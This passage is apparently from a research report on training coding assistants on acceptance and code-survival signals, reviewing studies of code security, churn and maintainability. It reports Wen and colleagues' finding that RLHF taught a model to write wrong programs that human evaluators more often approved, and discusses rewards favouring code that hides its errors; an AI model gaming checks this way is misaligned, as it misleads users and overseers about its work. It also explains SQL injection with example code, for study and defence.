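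If the mistakes become correct code, the acceptance rate rises by exactly the same amount, so a vendor that looks only at acceptance can't tell whether it has improved the model or made its errors harder to see. Careful experts could tell by examining a sample of 50 accepted suggestions. They should find about 8 flawed ones if the model has improved and about 19 if its errors have become harder to see.

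### An experiment with paid evaluators

The example assumes that training can make mistakes harder to see without making them rarer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for output that people are likely to approve. One of their experiments used short, difficult programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

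The researchers didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train on, so they designed a reward to imitate those verdicts. In a pilot, evaluators usually judged a program by writing two or three simple tests. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise. The researchers used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned to imitate correct solutions.

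They then hired ten students with Python experience to judge programs from before and after this training, using 250 problems. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The students didn't know which version of the model had written each program.

Approval rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The students' verdicts were wrong 31.3% of the time for the model before training and 45.7% after. On problems that both versions got wrong, the students approved 29.6% of the earlier version's programs and 47.9% of the later version's.

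The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. Nine of the ten still made more errors, although with so few people the increase is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wen and colleagues also found that after training, incorrect programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, even though training had not used those tests. These programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so students found them harder to read and relied more on their own tests. They also contained fewer of the lines that students checked first, such as ones that might read past the end of a list. In one case, the program written before training passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test that a student tried. The one written after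 training passed only 27% of the full set but passed every test the students wrote.

### How far the result applies to acceptance

The experiment differs from a live product in several ways. The reward came from two tests, so the model never trained on anyone's approval. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and that was their only task. A developer who glances at a suggestion would probably miss more. But a developer also knows what her program is for and keeps using the code, so she may find a fault later.

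The experiment itself also has problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short at 384 tokens and limited the model's own programs to the same length. A model that can't read the whole problem will struggle to solve it. The length limit may also have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, which is one of the changes that Wen and colleagues attribute to the reward.

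The critics reran part of a companion experiment, in which a model answers questions about a long story and argues for its answer. In the original set-up, the model that assigned the rewards never saw the story, and the model in training saw only the beginning. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the whole text and switched to a newer language model, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from 49% to 72%. They didn't retrain the programming model or repeat the human evaluations. The original researchers told them that the restrictions were deliberate and reflected how little information real evaluators have, but the critics object that the original paper doesn't mention the restrictions.

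A result in the original paper suggests that the cut-off text isn't the whole explanation. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all the tests instead of only the two simplest, correctness improved. The model could evidently learn to write better programs, but the weaker reward did less to encourage this. Still, the size of the effect on evaluators is uncertain until someone repeats the programming experiment with complete problems and new evaluators.

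Chandna and colleagues consider it clear that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. They say this has already happened in products trained on feedback from users, and a developer's acceptance of a coding suggestion is feedback of this kind. Their doubts are about feedback from hired annotators, which they describe as importantly different.

### Reasons to expect acceptance to help

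Developers do prefer correct code. In Wen and colleagues' data, the correlation between a student's approval and a program's correctness was 0.49, twice the correlation between acceptance and perceived productivity in GitHub's survey. Even between two students judging the same program, the correlation was only 0.63. A vendor with no other signal would therefore learn something useful about correctness from human approval, at least until the model learns to win approval for incorrect code.

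Tools also make many flaws visible. In the study by Barke and colleagues, participants who wrote Rust relied on its compiler to find mistakes in suggestions, and one never ran the program during the task. If automatic checks exposed two thirds of hidden flaws before developers decided, and developers accepted those at the usual 4%, the acceptance rate for previously hidden flaws would fall from 50% to about 19%. Training would still reward turning a visible mistake into one of these flaws, since that would raise its chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points. Correcting the mistake would raise the chance by 46 points, about three times as much.

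An editor can check whether a suggestion compiles before showing it, as JetBrains does. But developers usually have to accept an inline suggestion before they can run their tests on it. A test failure then comes too late to affect the acceptance, and it helps training only if the reward also depends on what happens after the developer accepts.

Suggestions can also prevent flaws that a developer would have introduced. One of Barke's participants admitted that they would probably have forgotten a check that Copilot added, which made sure two users of a chat program were different people. A student in the study by Prather and colleagues also learned of a case from a completion. A more capable model can raise both acceptance and correctness, just as GPT-3.5 led the inline models in RealHumanEval on both acceptance and time saved.

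Whether training produces correct code or code that only looks correct depends largely on which is easier for the model to learn. For a simple function, writing correct code may be the easiest way to produce code that looks correct. This is less likely when the problem is hard or the developer can't see the requirement. In the invented example, fixing a visible mistake raises the code's chance of acceptance from 4% to 50%, but fixing a hidden flaw leaves it at 50%, so training on acceptance doesn't reward that fix. Many security vulnerabilities are hidden flaws of this kind, because the code works normally until someone attacks it.

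## Checking accepted code for security flaws

In Python, the order lookup that Nadia accepted might look like this:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

The line that begins with `query` joins the visitor's text onto a database command. For an ordinary address, the command requests one customer's orders. If a visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, it becomes

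`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'`

and because '1' always equals '1', the database returns every order in the shop. The safe version sends the address separately:

```python
def find_orders(db, email):
    query = """
        SELECT * FROM orders
        WHERE email = ?
    """
    return db.execute(query, (email,)).fetchall()
```

The question mark is a placeholder for a value. The database compares that value with the stored addresses and never runs it as a command.

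Suppose a test stores two orders for `ana@example.com` and checks that the function returns both. Either version passes. Whichever version Nadia accepts, the log records one acceptance, and the code is still in the file five minutes later. The log can reflect differences that affect her choice, such as the safe version's three extra lines, but it doesn't record what happens when an attacker fills in the form. In normal use, the problem would appear only with an unusual address such as `o'brien@example.com`, whose apostrophe would end the quoted text early and crash the insecure version.

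Finding such flaws requires scanning the code or attacking it. Researchers have done this with code that models write on set tasks, code that people write in experiments, and code that developers have committed to real projects.

### Testing models on risky tasks

Soon after GitHub released Copilot in 2021, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave it 89 incomplete programs to finish, each designed so that a naive completion could create a known type of weakness. Using GitHub's code scanner and their own inspection, they found that about 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable. Three of the 54 tasks that compared types of weakness tested for SQL injection, the flaw in the order lookup, and 33 of the 57 completions of those tasks had it. The researchers didn't check whether the programs worked or have human programmers finish the same files for comparison.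 A later replication, *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* (2023), found that the insecure share had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024).

Veracode, which sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws, has run a similar test on more than 100 models. In the 2025 edition, each of the 80 tasks had secure and insecure solutions, and models produced an insecure one 45% of the time, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%, up from 55% in the first report. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 68% of the time. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) says the models were tested without an agent's tools or any instructions about security.

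Results varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided SQL injection 83% of the time but log injection only 12% of the time. A current model would therefore probably write the safe order lookup. But if Nadia's function also records each search with `log.info("Lookup for " + email)`, a visitor can put a line break in the email box and forge an entry in the shop's log. This is usually less serious than exposing every order, but just as hard for a developer to notice when pressing Tab.

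These differences also make the average depend on which tasks the testers choose. A test with 90% SQL injection tasks and 10% log injection tasks would give a pass rate of

0.9 × 83% + 0.1 × 12% ≈ 76%,

and the reverse mixture would give 19% for exactly the same models.

Veracode concludes that security has stalled. A larger study, *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026), partly contradicts this. It tested 32 models from seven families, covering three successive versions of each family, and had each model write 100 programs for each of 119 tasks. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that both worked and passed the security tests than the first version did. But no family closed the gap between how much of its code worked and how much was also secure, and some of the newest models again made mistakes that their predecessors had avoided.

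### Agents that write working but insecure code

Other benchmarks test complete programs by running attacks against them. *BAXBENCH* (2025) contains 392 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application, and reports that its attacks succeed against around half of the programs that work.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks from existing open-source Python projects. Each task is based on a feature that a developer wrote with a security flaw, which the project later fixed. The researchers removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request included only a description of what the feature should do and a general reminder to consider security. Endor Labs, which sells a security tool for coding agents, extended SusVibes to 200 tasks and newer models in its *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026).

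*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LSCBench, the most recent of these benchmarks, which is built from 150 real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability is used for three tasks, in which an agent has to write the affected functions, the whole files or a larger part of the project. This makes 450 tasks in seven languages. The instructions never mention security. Hidden tests check whether the program works and whether an attack succeeds.

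The last column of this table gives the share of working solutions that failed the security tests. A developer who accepted every working solution to these tasks would accept security flaws at that rate.

| Benchmark | Agent | Works | Works and is secure | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SusVibes, extended | Cursor with GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
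| LSCBench | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

The best of the six models on LSCBench, Claude Fable 5, wrote working and secure code on 25.1% of the tasks.

One of the failures shows how ordinary insecure code can look. Kimi K3 had to write a source file that imports uploaded archives. It compiled the project, wrote 33 checks and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But its code read the uploaded files with a standard parser's default settings, which let whoever made a file decide what kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the parser's safe setting and passed.

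The models can often write safer code than they do by default. Wu and colleagues reran four of them with one extra sentence asking for an implementation free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure solutions rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while its share of working solutions, secure or not, fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models gained 16 or 17 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro gained about one. This matters for acceptance training because training changes what a model writes by default, and few developers add a security reminder to every request.

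### How human code scores on the same tasks

The researchers chose tasks in which a flaw was likely, so a failure rate of 72% doesn't mean that 72% of all agent-written code is insecure. Suppose Nadia accepts 1,000 functions in a year, and 30 of them involve risks like those in the benchmarks. An agent that gets 72% of those 30 wrong will give her about 22 insecure functions, or 2.2% of the total. If 300 of the functions involved such risks, the same agent would give her 216 insecure ones, or about 22%.

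The calculation counts only flaws that the benchmarks test for, so the other functions may have flaws too. Pearce and colleagues checked each program for a single type of weakness and noted that many contained others.

The rates also don't show that agents write less secure code than people. SusVibes and LSCBench kept a task only if the project's original code worked but failed the security tests, and the repaired code passed them. The original code therefore scores 0% for security and the repaired code 100%. Even an agent that scores 12% has avoided some mistakes that the original developers made. For a fair comparison, developers who had never seen the project would have to write the same features from the same descriptions.

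In tests based on real projects, a model may have seen the vulnerable code during training. Security experts who examined failed attempts on LSCBench found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 often reproduced the project's original code from memory, including the flaw. The failure rate may therefore overstate how often these models would make the same mistake in a new project.

### Experiments with and without an assistant

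An experiment with people can include the comparison group that the benchmarks lack. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave people five security-related programming tasks in Python, JavaScript and C, and let only some participants use an assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe that their code was secure.

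Sandoval and colleagues, in *Lost at C* (2022), found a much smaller effect when people wrote C code with suggestions from an early OpenAI model. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that the group with the assistant had 10% more security bugs than the group without it for the same amount of code.

The two results don't necessarily contradict each other. The participants did different tasks, and an assistant may be more dangerous when the programmer has to choose a secure method than when the hard part is writing ordinary C. Both experiments are from 2022, so neither gives a reliable estimate for current assistants. They remain useful because they compare programmers with and without an assistant. Most of the mistakes in the C experiment would apparently have occurred without one, which a benchmark that tests only models can't show.

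Perry's result about confidence is more relevant to acceptance, since overconfident developers have less reason to reject insecure code. But both experiments compare having an assistant with having none, so they don't show how an assistant trained on acceptance differs from one trained another way.

### Flaws in committed code

Field audits look for flaws in code that developers have accepted and committed. In *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) collected 7,703 files from public GitHub repositories that explicitly credited an AI tool. They found identifiable vulnerabilities in 12.1% of the files, or about 930. The rate was 16–19% for Python, around 9% for JavaScript, and 2.5–7% for TypeScript.

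This rate is much lower than the benchmark failure rates, partly because the sample includes many kinds of work. AI tools had generated documentation in 39% of the files. If none of those files could contain a security flaw, the rate among the rest would be 12.1/61, or about 20%.

The sample is also a poor guide to inline suggestions. More than 91% of the files credited ChatGPT and only 7.5% credited Copilot. A developer who copies a whole answer from a chat window may add a comment naming the source, but few people would label two lines they accepted with Tab. There was also no matching set of human-written files, so the 12.1% rate doesn't show whether AI made the code better or worse.

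*AI Code in the Wild* (2025) compares AI-generated and human-written code using a program that tries to distinguish them. The study applied the program to commits from 2022 to 2025 in the top 1,000 GitHub repositories and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to publicly listed vulnerabilities. Code labelled as AI-generated accounted for a larger share of some types of weakness than of the code overall. Nearly identical insecure passages also appeared in unrelated projects, which suggests that developers had accepted similar output from the same models.

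The comparison is between different kinds of code, though. Developers used AI mostly for tests, documentation and other routine code, and wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings themselves. AI-generated code could have a low vulnerability rate because developers give AI safer work, and a high rate for one type of flaw could be due to where they use it. The detector will also mislabel some code. Still, the study found that flaws introduced by AI lasted longer when people reviewed the code only superficially, as they might with any code that seems to work.

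### Does acceptance training make code less secure?

Training on acceptance makes code less secure only if the model writes some vulnerable code, developers accept it, the vendor rewards those acceptances, and the rewards make the model write vulnerable code more often.

The benchmarks show that models write vulnerable code, at least on risky tasks. Cursor says it trains Tab on accepted and rejected suggestions, and GitHub says it uses acceptance to help choose which model to release.

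Field audits show that developers accept some vulnerable code, since it ends up in their repositories. But the reward favors vulnerable code only if developers accept it *more often* than the safe alternative. If they accept both versions of the order lookup 35% of the time, the average reward is 0.35 whichever version the model prefers, so the reward favors neither. The earlier example assumed a gap, using invented acceptance rates of 40% for the insecure version and 30% for the safe one. None of the audits or experiments above measured the actual gap.

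A vendor could measure whether developers accept insecure suggestions more often than secure ones without training a new model. It would search its logs for suggested database queries and compare, in similar files, the acceptance rates of those that insecurely join strings and those that send values separately. It shouldn't adjust for the length of the suggestions, because if developers prefer the insecure version for being shorter, a model trained on acceptance will still learn to write it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 36% and 35%, the vendor would need about 36,000 suggestions of each kind. That is a lot for a university study but very little for a product as widely used as Tab.

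Equal acceptance rates wouldn't prove that the reward is harmless. A model can also raise its acceptance rate by replacing mistakes that developers notice with flaws they miss, as in the earlier example where both kinds of improvement looked the same on a dashboard.

The evidence is weakest for the final step, in which the reward makes the model less secure. In the closest experiment, by Wen and colleagues, training on a weak reward made wrong programs harder for people to detect. But that experiment didn't use human acceptance as the reward or check whether an attacker could exploit the programs. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents neglect security because companies train them mainly to pass tests, but they didn't train a model to check this explanation.

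In Endor Labs' tests in Cursor, Cursor's own model Composer 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote working code on 75.4% of tasks. Composer's code was also secure on 14.0% of tasks and Claude's on 20.7%. Cursor has used users' reactions in training, but this comparison can't show whether that made Composer's code less secure, because differences in the models' size, data or other training could also explain the gap. An older Claude model, Opus 4.6, wrote working code more often than either in the same editor, but its code was secure on only 11.2% of tasks.

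Santos de Moura and colleagues found that newer models write more secure code overall, which also counts against the simplest version of the worry. But this improvement combines the effects of every change in how companies train their models. Acceptance training could still be making code less secure while better data or reasoning improves security by more.

Flaws can spread through a project even if nobody trains on the acceptance log. If Nadia accepts an insecure lookup for orders, an agent may copy it when she asks for a lookup for refunds. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in C and C++ projects, and changed only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was insecure. For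 new web applications, the share was only 3.4 points lower beside an insecure application than with no neighbouring application. When asked to review the vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the flaw 69.9% of the time. Vulnerable code can also return when a later model trains on public repositories, which is separate from rewarding acceptance.

### An experiment that would settle it

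A vendor could answer the question by training two copies of one model, one on acceptance alone and the other on acceptance with a penalty for suggestions that fail a security check. Each copy would serve its own randomly chosen group of users, so that it learned from reactions to its own suggestions. After equal amounts of training, independent reviewers would audit both copies and the original model.

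Comparing only the two trained copies would show whether the security check helps. The starting model is necessary to find out whether acceptance training did any damage in the first place. With invented rates of insecure code, the results might look like this:

| Starting model | Acceptance alone | Acceptance and security check | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 38% | 22% | Acceptance training reduced security, and the check more than reversed the damage |
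| 30% | 30% | 22% | Acceptance training had no visible effect, but the check helped |
| 30% | 25% | 22% | Acceptance training improved security, and the check improved it a little further |

The reviewers would have to test all three models on identical, new projects. Otherwise, the copy trained on acceptance might look worse only because its users had accumulated insecure code for it to imitate. The reviewers would also need different security tests from the ones used in training, since the second copy may have learned to pass those tests without writing more secure code.

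The audit should report how much code works as well as how much is secure, because a model that writes no code would introduce no vulnerabilities. In the SusVibes study, asking an agent to identify likely risks before it started raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 11.8% to 14.5%, but lowered the share that worked, secure or not, from 57% to 50%.

Detecting a modest effect would take a large audit. If two models each produce working and secure code on about a quarter of LSCBench's 450 tasks, a difference of less than about 6 percentage points could be due to chance. Several attempts at each task would make the comparison more precise. Reviewers should also examine a random sample of suggestions that users accepted, to learn about ordinary work. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the vulnerability rate from 5% to 7%, they would need about 2,200 suggestions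 from each model. The vendor should also repeat the training several times, because a single run might produce a model that writes more or less secure code by chance.

Such an experiment might give some users less secure code than they would otherwise get. The editor could reduce that risk by scanning each suggestion after the developer accepts it and warning her of any flaws before she commits the file. The warning would come too late to change the acceptance the model trains on, although developers who see many warnings may start to check later suggestions more carefully.

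## Following accepted code after it is committed

A developer who accepts a wrong completion wastes time reviewing it and then deleting it, yet the acceptance is still logged as a success. For this reason, Ziegler and colleagues also measured whether code stays in the file. GitHub now tracks accepted and retained characters, and Cursor checks how much of an agent's edit remains. How useful these checks are depends on how soon after acceptance someone can notice a defect.

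### How long defects take to appear

The table places five defects in Nadia's shop on a rough timeline.

| Time after acceptance | Defect | What exposes it | Earliest check likely to register it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A misspelled variable name | The editor underlines it | 30 seconds |
| Minutes | `average_order` divides by zero | A test with an empty list fails | 5 minutes, if she runs the test at once |
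| Days | The average includes refunded orders | A colleague compares it with the accounts | Two-week churn |
| Months | Orders have no field for a currency | The shop starts selling abroad | None of these |
| Perhaps never | The order lookup allows SQL injection | An attacker or a security scan | None of these |

The 30-second check mostly removes suggestions that developers accepted so they could look at them. The five-minute check leaves enough time for a quick test run, but a developer who writes for twenty minutes before running anything will fix her mistakes after both checks are over.

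A vendor can't solve this just by waiting longer. Ziegler and colleagues expect that a completion eventually becomes an ordinary part of the program, so later changes to it are weak evidence about the assistant. If Nadia rewrites a function in May because the shop has changed its delivery company, she isn't correcting a flaw in the suggestion she accepted in March.

### Computing churn from version history

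Once Nadia commits her code, anyone with access to the repository can follow it without the editor's logs. Git, the program that most projects use to store their history, can show which commit last changed each line. To measure code churn, an analyst takes the lines that developers committed in some period and follows each one forward for two weeks:

churn = committed lines rewritten or deleted within 14 days / all committed lines.

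Suppose the shop's developers commit 1,000 lines in the first week of March. Within 14 days of committing each line, they delete 30 of the lines, rewrite 25 and change only the indentation of another 40. Churn is 5.5% if the analyst ignores indentation changes and 9.5% if the analyst counts them.

Churn and short-term retention both miss rewrites made after the retention check but before the commit. If Nadia accepts a function at 2:00, rewrites it at 2:40 and commits the file at 3:00, the five-minute check records a success. The rewrite doesn't count as churn because the history contains only the version she committed.

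### GitClear's reports

GitClear, which sells tools for analysing developers' work, published some of the earliest evidence on churn since AI coding assistants came into use. In *Coding on Copilot*, Harding and Kloster (2024) studied 153 million changed lines from commercial customers and open-source projects. Besides churn, they counted moved lines and copy/pasted lines. Moved lines are those that developers transfer to another file or function, often so that several features can share them. Copy/pasted lines appear in more than one place in the same commit.

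| Year | Churned | Copy/pasted | Moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.3% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| 2021 | 3.6% | 8.4% | 24.8% |
| 2022 | 4.0% | 9.4% | 20.5% |
| 2023 | 5.5% | 10.5% | 16.9% |

The report also gives a churn rate of 7.1% for 2024, a projection GPT-4 produced by fitting a curve to the earlier years.

Harding and Kloster attribute the trend to conflicting incentives. A suggestion system gains by proposing whatever developers are most likely to accept, while maintainers want as little code to read as possible. Suppose Nadia needs to display a price and the assistant offers a new six-line function, although the shop's code already has one in another file. The new function works, so she accepts it. When the tax rules change, someone has to find and correct both functions. Harding and Kloster also point out that duplicated code tends to stay, because removing it takes effort and few developers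 enjoy it. A retention check would therefore reward the duplicate for months.

The explanation is reasonable, but the data can't confirm it. GitClear didn't know which lines an assistant had written. It reports a correlation of 0.98 between churn and Copilot use, but this is based on one churn figure per year and assumed levels of use (none in 2021, 5–10% in 2022 and 30% in 2023). Almost any two quantities that rose over those years would correlate strongly. The trend in moved code also fits the explanation badly. Its share fell by about 17% in both 2022 and 2023, even though assumed Copilot use at least tripled between those years.

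The share of moved code can fall even if developers move as much code as before. Suppose a team moves 25 lines a day and changes 75 others. If an assistant helps it add another 50 lines a day, the moved share drops from 25% to 25/150, or 17%, which is nearly the same as GitClear's figure for 2023. This dilution can't explain the rise in the shares of churned and copied code, though, because it would have lowered those shares too.

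The next edition, GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025), extended the data to 211 million lines, through the end of 2024. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reported that copy-pasted lines had outnumbered moved lines and that duplicated blocks of five or more lines had become eight times as frequent during 2024. GitClear's headline was "4x more code cloning", so the size of the increase evidently depends on what one counts.

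GitClear first measured how much each developer used AI in January 2026. Harding (2026), in *AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers*, combined GitClear's data with usage records from Cursor, Copilot and Claude Code for 2,172 developer-weeks. Regular AI users churned 87 lines a week, more than nine times the 9 lines churned by people who didn't use AI. Regular users also produced 4.2 times as much, so their churn per unit of output was a little over twice as high.

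Much of this gap probably reflects who uses AI. Harding, GitClear's chief executive, thinks heavy users are more often senior and more often at startups, and that they use AI most in their busiest weeks. When he compared regular users with their own work a year earlier, the difference in output shrank from 4.2 times to 25%. The churn multiple compares different people, so it could shrink in the same way. Harding acknowledges that GitClear's earlier reports showed only long-term correlations. In the new one, GitClear offers to produce the same figures for readers' own teams.

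The newest edition covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. According to LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), duplication has risen by 81% and moved code has fallen by 70%. Developers also update or remove code that is more than a year old 74% less than in 2023. Churn, a major focus of the first report, has risen "only somewhat", according to Harding. These figures still compare one period with another, and a quarter of commits now involve AI, so they don't show how AI-assisted code differs from other code.

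### Cursor projects against similar projects

A better test compares projects that adopt an assistant with similar ones that don't. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) found 806 open-source repositories containing a Cursor settings file and dated adoption from the file's first commit. It matched these with 1,380 repositories that used the same programming languages, had been about equally active, and never adopted Cursor during the study.

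The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a project's code has 100 warnings before it adopts Cursor and 150 afterwards, while a matched project goes from 100 to 115 over the same months. Without Cursor, the first project would probably also have reached about 115, so the estimated effect is 150/115 − 1, or about 30%. This estimate is valid only if the two projects would otherwise have followed similar trends. He and colleagues compared trends in the months before adoption to check this and found no significant difference.

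| Outcome | Estimated effect of adopting Cursor | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Complexity | +41.6% | Yes |
| Density of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |

The warnings come from a program that reads code without running it and flags likely problems, some of which are false alarms. The complexity score estimates how hard the code is for a person to follow.

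The gain in speed was brief. In the first month, projects added several times as many lines as the researchers would have expected without Cursor, and made 55% more commits. By the third month, neither measure differed significantly from the expected level, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. When He and colleagues accounted for project size in a second model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. Projects with more complexity and more warnings also added less code in the following month. This effect is too small to explain the whole loss of speed, since complexity would have to rise by about 300% to cancel the initial gain. The researchers suspect that many developers tried Cursor, became frustrated and stopped using it.

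A settings file shows only that somebody tried Cursor, and some of the comparison projects surely used other assistants. Both problems would probably make the estimates too small. Consistent with this, the quality effects were larger in projects where the people who edited the settings file also made most of the commits. As in the study by Demirer and colleagues, teams may also have adopted Cursor at the start of a busy period, which would add code and complexity even without Cursor. The adoptions date from January 2024 to March 2025, so the results may not apply to current agents.

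The study partly supports GitClear's account. Code became harder to maintain after developers adopted an assistant, but the rise in duplication, GitClear's most consistent finding, was too small to distinguish from chance. The study doesn't test acceptance training, since Cursor's users could choose among general-purpose models from several companies. It does show that developers committed code that made their projects more complex, a problem that wouldn't show up in a keypress or a five-minute check.

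### Following the lines that agents wrote

He and colleagues measured whole projects, so they couldn't tell what happened to the code that Cursor wrote. *Will It Survive?* (2026) follows 648,959 individual lines from pull requests that 215 open-source projects merged. Some of the pull requests came from agents such as Copilot and Devin, and others came from people. The researchers recorded when someone first changed or deleted each line, up to the end of 2025.

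The study compared the two groups with a hazard ratio. Its main estimate was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), which means that among lines not yet changed, an agent's line was 17% less likely to change in the next short interval than a human line in the same project. By the end of 2025, people or agents had modified 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones.

This is evidence against the idea that agents produce disposable code, but the same team found that the answer depends heavily on how one measures survival. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) ran 88 versions of the analysis with different choices about what to count.

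The figure of 0.83 gives every pull request the same weight. When every line counted equally instead, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Analysts also have to choose whether to count code that developers copied from other projects or generated with a tool. Developers tend to replace such files whole, which changes thousands of lines at once. These files contained 34.1% of the human lines and under 4% of the agents' lines. Including them, with each line counted equally, raised the share of human lines that someone had modified from 30.1% to 50.3%. An analyst who left them in would conclude that human code was far less durable, mainly because people had updated their libraries.

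The longer survival came from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot. For Devin, which takes on whole tasks by itself, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects seemed to show that its code changed sooner than human code. Those comparisons treated every line as separate evidence, even though a developer who deletes a 500-line file has made only one decision. After Rahman and colleagues allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than they got by shuffling the labels at random.

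Other studies also disagree with one another. Rahman and colleagues describe one in which human-written lines survived longer than those of every agent it covered. Another found no significant difference in survival, but 49% more corrective changes to agents' code than to human code. When Rahman and colleagues applied five published methods to their own data, changing a single choice was enough to alter each result.

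A short observation window can also hide a difference between agents and people. Fourteen days after the merge, 8.3% of lines from supervised agents had changed, compared with 12.0% of Devin's and 9.6% of human-written lines. For all agents together, the hazard ratio in those two weeks was 1.01, so a standard churn measure would have shown no difference between agents and people, although one appeared later.

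None of these studies gave agents and people the same tasks. If developers mostly ask Copilot for small, self-contained changes, its code may last longer because the work was easier.

### Why code survives

Survival is hard to interpret because code can stay unchanged for different reasons. In Nadia's shop, the assistant-written function that rounds prices to the nearest cent has stayed the same since March because it works, while the assistant-written order lookup has stayed the same because nobody has opened the file.

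The discount calculation has lasted for a worse reason. An agent wrote it without tests, as 400 lines of special cases for loyalty cards and expired vouchers. Two developers have wanted to simplify it but left it alone because neither could tell which customers' prices would change.

Nadia also asked the agent for a rough gift-wrapping page to show the shop's owner. The owner liked the idea, and on Friday Nadia deleted all 250 lines and built the real page. A reward for code that survives two weeks would give the prototype no credit, although it had served its purpose, and would give full credit to the insecure lookup and the discount calculation.

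Most changes to existing code aren't repairs. In *Will It Survive?*, repairs made up 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code and 32.5% of those that modified human code. The rest added features, tidied the code or had other purposes. These shares are uncertain because the study sorted commits by keywords in their messages. Rahman and colleagues later found that this method agreed poorly with human judgments, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. A vendor could therefore use a language model to identify repairs and penalize the assistant only for code that needed them, though this would miss any flaw that nobody had repaired.

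### What retention adds to the reward

Suppose developers accept 100 suggestions. Of these, 70 are sound, 12 have mistakes that developers fix within five minutes, 10 have mistakes that someone fixes later but within two weeks, and 8 have mistakes that nobody finds in that time. For simplicity, assume that nobody changes sound code.

| Condition for a reward | Suggestions rewarded | Flawed share |
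|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 100 | 30% |
| Unchanged after 5 minutes | 88 | 20% |
| Unchanged after 2 weeks | 78 | 10% |

Retention improves on acceptance alone because each check removes mistakes that acceptance would have rewarded. The 8 hidden flaws still receive the full reward every time.

Waiting two weeks to check whether code survives also makes the data off-policy if the vendor updates its model often. Cursor updated Tab every 1.5 to 2 hours, and at that rate the reward would apply to a model 168 to 224 versions old. A vendor could still use two-week survival to compare two models in an A/B test, where the delay matters less.

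Rewarding survival may also encourage code that conceals its own failures. The earlier version of `average_order` crashed when a customer had no orders. An assistant could write this instead:

```python
def average_order(orders):
    try:
        return sum(o.total for o in orders) / len(orders)
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The function now returns 0 whenever anything goes wrong. If a colleague renames `total` in the rest of the program, every customer's average becomes 0 and no error appears. According to LeadDev, GitClear's newest edition found 47% more code that suppresses errors this way than in its base year. Harding says this is because AI "strongly prefers to write code that won't be labeled as a defect". Nobody has shown that training on acceptance or retention caused the increase, but rewarding code for surviving would encourage this kind of error suppression.

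Suppose developers accept 100 copies of each version. Within two weeks, they rewrite 40 copies of the crashing version, after a customer without orders opens the page, but only 5 copies of the version that hides errors. They also rewrite 5 copies of a correct version, which checks for an empty list and lets other errors appear, in the course of ordinary changes. The crashing version receives an average reward of 0.60, and the other two receive 0.95. As with acceptance, the model would be rewarded as much for hiding the mistake as for fixing it.

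## Using merged pull requests as a signal for coding agents

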